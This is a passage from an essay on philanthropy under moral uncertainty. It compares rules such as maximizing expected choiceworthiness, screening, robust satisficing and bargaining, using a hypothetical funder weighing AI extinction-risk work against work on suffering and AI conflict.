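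John and colleagues distinguish this from preventing the harm, as when someone drops a brick over another person's foot but catches it in time. They argue that on standard non-consequentialist theories, only prevention makes the original act permissible. They think ordinary carbon offsetting is more like Marvin's donation, because weather is so chaotic that releasing carbon in one place and removing it in another will cause storms to hit different people, even if the total amount in the air stays the same. They also see a slippery slope. If benefits to other people can make a small wrong permissible, and can always do the same for a slightly worse one, then a large enough donation could excuse even arson.

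Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, thinks some offsets are permissible even though they don't prevent the original harm. In one example, someone is about to receive a painful shock whose strength depends on the weights on a scale. A bystander adds a red one-pound weight and removes a blue one. The red weight still makes the shock worse than it would be without it, but the swap seems fine. Deigan suggests that the duty is to avoid adding to a harm overall, counting everything one does to increase or reduce it. Barry and Cullity (2021) likewise conclude that pairing a risky action with one that reduces risk sometimes, but not always, makes the combination permissible.

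Whether C reduces the harm that A risks depends on how preventing extinction would lead to suffering. If the danger is that AI systems spread through space and fight each other, C reduces the same harm that A makes more likely, as in Deigan's swap. But C mostly helps different victims if the danger comes from people creating huge numbers of miserable digital minds. In that case, on a suffering-focused view that includes a duty not to cause harm, the funder would do better to pair A with work to protect those minds.

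Some views go further and hold that nothing can compensate for certain violations. St Jules accepts that a portfolio containing such a violation will generally violate the rule too. Screening whole portfolios then excludes the same intervention as screening each part. Huemer would answer that the prison case counts against such duties, since they would stop Mary from helping both prisoners. That reply is most persuasive when the people harmed also receive the larger benefit, which may not be true of A and C.

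Consequentialists have a simpler objection to offsetting, which is that people can usually do the beneficial part without the harmful part, as John and colleagues note. Someone who accepts the suffering-focused view would ask the funder to pay for C without A, rather than accept both because their effects cancel.

### One funder or the whole field

A funder who tests portfolios must also decide whose spending to include. Suppose nine other funders have budgets the same size as hers. If five of them pay for C and four pay for A, their combined score on the suffering-focused view is 150 − 80 = 70. If she then spends everything on A, the field still scores 50. A test of the whole field would therefore let her choose the option that MEC recommends, without losing any expected value.

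If eight of the others pay for A and only one pays for C, they score −160 + 30 = −130. Even if she spends her whole budget on C, the field scores −100. None of her choices passes, so the rule must also say what to do in that case, such as reducing the harm as much as possible. St Jules notes that hedging as a community could require many people to work on whatever the community is currently making worse, and thinks this could shift people from global health and extinction risk towards animals and the prevention of extreme suffering.

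St Jules doubts there is any fundamental reason to judge the community's portfolio. Moral reasons may apply to each person's own conduct, or they may apply equally to everyone, but it would be strange if they depended on membership of a loosely defined group of donors. A commenter who thought moral reasons apply equally to everyone suggested trying to improve "the portfolio of the universe". The funder would then ask what difference her money makes, and on each moral view her grant to A makes the same difference whether four or eight other funders support A.

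Coordination can still be useful in practice. If one funder could afford only Project 1 and another only Project 2, each would refuse if they screened alone, but they could gain 7 points on both views by agreeing to fund one each. They would need to track who was offsetting what. If two funders each spent 60% of a budget on A and both relied on the same 40% grant to C to offset the harm, each could believe that her own portfolio was harmless, but together they would score −24 + 12 = −12 on the suffering-focused view.

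## Reasons for caution, and rules between a veto and maximizing

Although the difficulty of comparing moral theories does not justify a veto, the funder has other reasons to be careful with contested interventions. Her estimates could be badly wrong, some harms would be permanent, and people with opposing moral views can waste money by working against each other. These reasons for screening interventions apply even if all her moral views share a scale of value.

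### Large estimates are often too large

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than she estimated. Some of her estimates will be too high and others too low, and a project is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects even people whose estimates are right on average.

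Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options, with errors that had a standard deviation of 1. The results depend on how far apart the options' true values are:

| Gap between one option and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper. A mistake in the first simulation had made the curse look much weaker. For a gap of 1, the original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22.

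The curse is worst for projects that are hard to evaluate, because their estimates can be too high by a larger amount. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average value of similar projects, and to move unreliable estimates furthest:

corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior mean is what the funder expects a project to be worth before studying it. The prior variance measures how much the true values of projects differ, and the error variance measures how unreliable an estimate is.

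Suppose the prior mean is 10 and the prior variance is 100. Work to prevent extinction by AI (A) has an error variance of 400, and work on conflict between AI systems (C) has one of 25. The weights are then 100/500 = 0.2 for A and 100/125 = 0.8 for C, and the corrected totals are:

- A: 10 + 0.2 × (49 − 10) = 17.8
- C: 10 + 0.8 × (10.6 − 10) ≈ 10.5

A's lead shrinks from 38.4 points to about 7.3, and the funder loses 41% of the expected value by choosing C, down from 78%. A more sceptical funder might switch to C. With a prior mean of 0, A is still ahead, at 9.8 to C's 8.5 or so, but C overtakes it if A's error variance is above roughly 480.

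This is a good reason to discount A but not to give its critics a veto. With these variances, A's corrected total is negative only if the prior mean is below about −12, which would mean that projects like A usually do considerable harm. A funder who believed that would also have a reason to avoid A under MEC.

The discount should also apply to the score of −20 that makes A fail the screen, since it is just as much a guess about the distant future. If the weight is again 0.2 and similar projects average 0 on the suffering-focused view, the corrected score is −4. A still fails the screen, because shrinking a negative number towards zero doesn't change its sign.

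Noisy estimates can also lead the screen to reject good projects. Suppose a project is truly worth 5 points on each of three views, and the funder's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate has a 31% chance of being negative, so there is a 67% chance that at least one is negative and the screen rejects the project.

The correction is much harder to apply in practice. Nobody has observed the true value of many projects to prevent extinction, so the funder has to guess the variances. Her errors may also be related, and a mistaken assumption that raised every estimate by the same amount would not change their order. She can still discount weak evidence without an exact formula. The charity evaluator GiveWell has multiplied the measured effect of deworming on people's incomes by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from a single experiment.

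### Permanent harm and wasted effort

The funder can stop paying for incident reporting (D) if it turns out to be useless, but if preventing extinction allowed suffering to spread across space, that might be impossible to undo. Some philosophers think imposing a risk on others is acceptable only to the extent that any harm could be reversed, repaired or compensated. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists this as one of several standards of acceptable risk.

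Extinction is permanent too. A funder who wanted to avoid irreversible outcomes would have to compare how likely and how bad each one was, which screening does not involve. The scores in her table should already include permanent harm, so a veto on top of them would count it twice. The strongest reason for caution is that she might learn something important by waiting. The value of waiting depends on what she could learn and what she would lose in the meantime.

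*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates the argument from wasted effort clearly. Jane is torn equally between the total view and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people. She could pay for fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets. In the paper's illustration, spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the total view and −10 on anti-natalism. Contraception has the opposite scores, and bed nets are worth 3 on both. If Jane splits her money evenly between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel and she achieves nothing on either view, so she should buy bed nets instead.

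Screening gives this answer, but so does MEC if the views share a scale, since fertility treatment and contraception both have an expected total of 0. The rules differ if Jane has more than 65% credence in one of the views. At 70%, for example, she would follow MEC by funding the project that is best on that view, which has an expected total of 4. If another donor had the opposite credences and did the same, their donations would cancel out, although buying bed nets would have been better on both views.

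This is a good reason for donors to make agreements, but the agreement they reach may not be the one that screening selects. Suppose one donor supports the treaty (B) because of the total view, and another pays to block it because of the person-affecting view. Both would do better if they spent the money on A, which ranks first on both views. Screening would rule out A because it is bad on a third view, even if nobody who held that view was spending money to oppose the two donors.

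The funder can also include likely opposition in her estimates. If there were a 50% chance that opponents would completely cancel the effects of A, its expected total would be 24.5, still more than twice C's. She would prefer C for this reason only if the chance were above 78%.

### Robust satisficing

Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making, a method for the many policy decisions in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, then look for a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of them. One early study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a mixture of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The mixture was better than taxes alone if there was at least a moderate chance both of severe climate damage and of markets departing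 from the standard economic model.

The rule behind this method is robust satisficing, or choosing the option that is good enough on the widest range of plausible probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think it addresses a real worry, which is that a policy that looks best on someone's best-guess probabilities could be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

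But they don't think the answer is to require unanimity. If a policy had to be the best on every plausible set of probabilities, the climate study would presumably support no policy. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such a rule gives each set of probabilities a veto. Screening is less demanding, because an intervention only has to be at least as good as doing nothing on each view, but it has the same fault of giving each view a veto.

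They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixed climate policy and 40% prefer a tax. If there are two versions of the mixed policy and each voter can choose only one option, the majority may split evenly between them, so the tax will win. Approval voting can avoid this because supporters of one mixed policy can also vote for the other.

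For this to work reliably, the standard for "good enough" has to be fixed in advance. RAND's analysts usually measure how far a policy falls short of the best available one, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, particularly when the aim is to avoid catastrophe, because an event that destroyed all life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

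They reach no firm verdict on the rule. Counting how many sets of probabilities favour a policy seems to require a probability for each set, which the method was supposed to avoid, and some other voting system might be even better. They consider only uncertainty about facts, although RAND's researchers also wanted strategies that do well under different values.

The funder could adapt the rule by adding up, for each intervention, her credence in the views on which it is good enough. If "good enough" means scoring at least 10 points, A is good enough on views with a combined credence of 80%, the treaty and incident reporting on 50%, and C on 20%, so she should choose A. If it means scoring at least 0, C and incident reporting both reach 100%, so the rule selects the same interventions as the first step of screening. She can set a separate threshold for each view, so she doesn't need to compare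 the views' units, but her choice depends heavily on where she sets the thresholds.

### The temptation to explain away harm

People who aim for robustness may also become worse at noticing harm. One writer on AI and animal welfare argued in 2026 that someone committed to robust interventions will feel immense pressure when she finds a scenario in which her favourite project does harm. She may invent a reason why the project is still good. If she instead stated the assumptions under which the project does good, she could test them and compare the project with the alternatives.

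This argument is about robustness across possible futures, but robustness across moral views creates the same temptation. The screen has a sharp cutoff, so hiding a tiny harm can decide whether a project gets any money. Under MEC, the project's supporters would gain almost nothing by hiding it.

### Giving reasons for imposing a risk

Van de Poel also rejects MEC, but for a different reason. When officials impose a risk on the public, they should be able to explain why they think it is justified. His example is a government deciding whether to order a lockdown during a pandemic:

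| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.3) | Social justice theory (0.5) | Libertarian theory (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

MEC recommends a full lockdown. Van de Poel thinks a government couldn't justify the lockdown to its citizens by pointing to the calculation, because the total doesn't show how the moral reasons behind the three theories combine.

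This is a fair criticism of a government that publishes only the number 31. But the government could also explain that a full lockdown gives vulnerable people the most protection, and that it thinks this protection is probably important enough to justify the loss of freedom. Van de Poel accepts that weighing reasons against each other can justify a decision, but objects to mixing those reasons with credences. Yet people often explain a choice by saying how likely they think an objection is to be correct.

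A funder who screens projects can explain more easily why she funded one, since she can say that it is at least as good as doing nothing on every view she takes seriously. Rejecting a project is harder to justify. She would have to tell people who wanted protection from extinction that she refused because of a view she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong.

Other rules do no better in the lockdown case. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst score is highest, recommends no lockdown because of a theory with only 20% credence. Van de Poel criticises it for ignoring credences. Screening would leave the government with whatever policy it already had, because whichever of the three options that was, each of the others is worse on at least one theory.

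Van de Poel recommends deliberation instead of a formula. Moral theories may draw attention to different reasons that all matter, so officials should look for a judgement that fits these reasons together. They could imagine looking back on each possible outcome and try to avoid any that would be unacceptable on a credible theory. This resembles screening, but an unacceptable outcome is much worse than one that falls slightly below a baseline. If every option could lead to an unacceptable outcome, officials may have to look for the least unacceptable one, and van de Poel allows that formal rules might help then.

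### A proportional veto

One compromise is to exclude an intervention only if its harms are large relative to its benefits. Suppose the funder weights each harm and benefit by her credence, and drops any intervention whose total harm is more than 10% of its total benefit:

- A: harm = 0.2 × 20 = 4; benefit = 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 53; ratio = 7.5%
- B: harm = 0.3 × 15 = 4.5; benefit = 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 31; ratio = 14.5%

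A passes and the treaty fails. She chooses A without losing any expected value. A limit of 0% would be the same as the first step of screening, while a limit of 100% would exclude only interventions with a negative expected total, which MEC would never choose over doing nothing.

The proportional veto stops unlikely views from blocking a project because of a minor harm. If the funder gave 0.01 credence to a view on which C scored −1, the harm would be about 0.1% of the benefit. But if A were unavailable, the rule would require her to choose C over the treaty and lose 60% of the treaty's expected total.

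The rule also needs a common scale, and A passes only narrowly. If every suffering-focused score were a third larger, A's ratio would rise just above 10% and A would fail. The 10% limit is also hard to defend, since a 5% limit would exclude A and a 15% limit would admit the treaty. A funder who trusts her scale enough to calculate these ratios could calculate the expected totals instead.

### Bargaining between moral views

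Bargaining offers a way to give several views some influence without a common scale. The funder imagines that each view has a representative and asks what budget they would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a version based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, in which views with more credence have more bargaining power. It selects the option x that gives the highest value of:

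(CW₁(x) − CW₁(d))^p₁ × (CW₂(x) − CW₂(d))^p₂ × …

Here d is the fallback if the representatives fail to agree, and each view must do at least as well as it would under d. Because the formula multiplies the gains, it favours sharing them. With two equally powerful views, gains of 4 and 4 give a larger product than gains of 2 and 6.

Suppose the fallback is doing nothing, and returns are constant. If the funder spends a share a of her budget on A and the rest on C, she has to maximize:

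(8 + 92a)^0.5 × (30 − 50a)^0.2 × (2 + 8a)^0.3

The product is highest when she spends about 45% on A and 55% on C, and adding the treaty or incident reporting would lower it. This split scores about 50 on the total view, 7 on the suffering-focused view and 6 on the person-affecting view. The expected total is 28, a loss of about 43%.

If she multiplies every suffering-focused score by 10, the product grows by the same factor for every possible split of the budget, so the best split stays the same. Bargaining also prevents one very large score from dominating the decision. If A scored 1,000,000 on the total view instead of 100, its share of the budget would rise only from 45% to 47%. This is a disadvantage if the larger score is believable, because the funder is then ignoring a good reason to spend more on A.

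Each view can still veto the whole budget when the fallback is doing nothing. If the funder gives the suffering-focused view a credence of only 0.01 and divides the rest in the original proportions, A's share rises to just 59%. It can't exceed 60%, the same limit as under portfolio screening.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a different fallback, in which each view owns a share of the budget equal to its credence and can spend it without the others' permission. Part of their motivation was the idea that people torn between causes should divide their donations in proportion to their credences. The philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear to divide their giving in a similar way. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a related theory in which moral views can trade and make contracts.

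MEC rarely divides money this way, because with constant returns no mixture can beat the best single project. Under this form of bargaining, the funder's total and person-affecting views together control 80% of the budget, which goes to A, and the suffering-focused view controls the other 20%, which goes to C. No other budget would be better for one view without being worse for another, so negotiation would not change this split. The expected total is 41.3, a loss of 16%. The budget scores −10 on the suffering-focused view, so it would fail a screen applied to the budget as a whole. If the funder's credence in that view were 0.01, A would get 99% of the money.

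The choice of fallback therefore makes a large difference, and it is partly a moral choice. Doing nothing protects unlikely views from harm, while giving each view its own share treats the views more like property owners, who may sometimes spend their money in ways that others dislike.

For projects that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest imagining a lottery in which each view's chance of determining the decision equals the funder's credence in it. A would have an 80% chance of being chosen. The funder could actually hold the lottery or choose its most likely result, which is A. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it is acceptable to settle serious moral questions at random.

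Another problem is deciding how many choices to bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She splits her credence equally between a total utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which it matters far more that she doesn't kill. If she bargains over both decisions together, she can follow each theory on the decision that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk. If she bargains over them separately, the result is a coin toss for each.

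Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should bargain over any plan she can decide on now, which includes both choices. The funder should likewise bargain over her whole annual budget if she can plan it in advance. They report that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than MEC.

### Learning more before an irreversible choice

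Moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to delay a decision or to choose a plan that is easy to change. Van de Poel thinks MEC leaves out such reasons, but MEC can include them if waiting to learn more is one of the options.

Suppose the funder could find out which of her views is right before she spent anything. She would choose A if it was the total or person-affecting view, and C if it was the suffering-focused view. Her expected total would be:

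0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 59

This is 10 points more than choosing A now, so even perfect knowledge would not be worth the wait if the delay reduced what she could achieve by more than about 17%. That could easily happen if AI systems are advancing quickly and the best chances to prevent extinction come early.

Real inquiry would give her much less than certainty. If she keeps the ratio between her other two credences fixed, C overtakes A only when her credence in the suffering-focused view is above about 55%. An inquiry that might raise that credence from 20% to 40% would not change her decision, so it would be worth nothing for this purpose. But suppose an inquiry has a 25% chance of raising her credence to 80% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 0. She would switch to C in the first case, and the inquiry would be worth about 7 points.

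She might gain more by learning how the views compare. Suppose again that she holds the other two columns fixed, and thinks 0.27 and 26.7 are equally likely to be the right multiplier for every suffering-focused score. C then has the higher expected total, at 85.4. If she could learn the right multiplier before choosing, she would choose A in one case and C in the other, for an average of (51.9 + 164.6) / 2 ≈ 108, about 23 points more than she would expect from choosing C without knowing.

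Inquiry is less useful to a funder who screens, because the suffering-focused view keeps its veto however low her credence in it falls. What she learns can let her choose A only if she stops taking the view seriously or changes her mind about how it scores A.

She doesn't always have to choose between waiting and acting. If most of A's possible harm would come later, she could fund A for a year while paying for moral inquiry, and stop funding A if the case against it became strong enough. This would work best for projects whose effects people could still change. It would be much riskier for a project that might soon commit humanity to settling space.

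### Comparing the rules

Like MEC, the proportional veto needs a common scale because it adds harms and benefits from different views. The first step of screening uses only the signs of the scores, so it doesn't need one. Bargaining uses the sizes of the gaps between scores within each view, but doesn't need a common unit. Maximin doesn't use those gaps, but it requires comparing how bad the worst results are on different views.

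The table gives every loss on the funder's original scale, even for rules that don't use a scale. The figures for bargaining and portfolio screening assume constant returns.

| Rule | Choice | Loss | Common scale needed? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | A | 0% | Yes | A large benefit on one view can outweigh harm on another |
| MEC with a discount for unreliable estimates | A | 0% | Yes | The funder can judge how unreliable each estimate is |
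| My Favourite Theory | A | 0% | No | Only the most credible view matters, however much is at stake on the others |
| Robust satisficing, threshold of 10 points | A | 0% | No, if each view has its own threshold | It matters whether a score is good enough, but not by how much |
| Proportional veto, limit of 10% | A | 0% | Yes | Harm becomes unacceptable at a fixed share of the benefit |
| Bargaining, each view spends its own share if there is no deal | 80% A, 20% C | 16% | No | Each view is entitled to a share of the money equal to its credence |
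| Screening whole portfolios | 60% A, 40% C | 31% | Only to choose among portfolios that pass | A benefit can make up for a harm on the same view |
| Bargaining, nothing happens if there is no deal | 45% A, 55% C | 43% | No | No view should do worse than if the funder did nothing |
| Screening single interventions | C | 78% | Only to choose among interventions that pass | Any harm on a serious view rules an intervention out |
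| Maximin | C or incident reporting | 78% or 86% | Yes, for levels of value | Only the worst score matters, whatever the credence |
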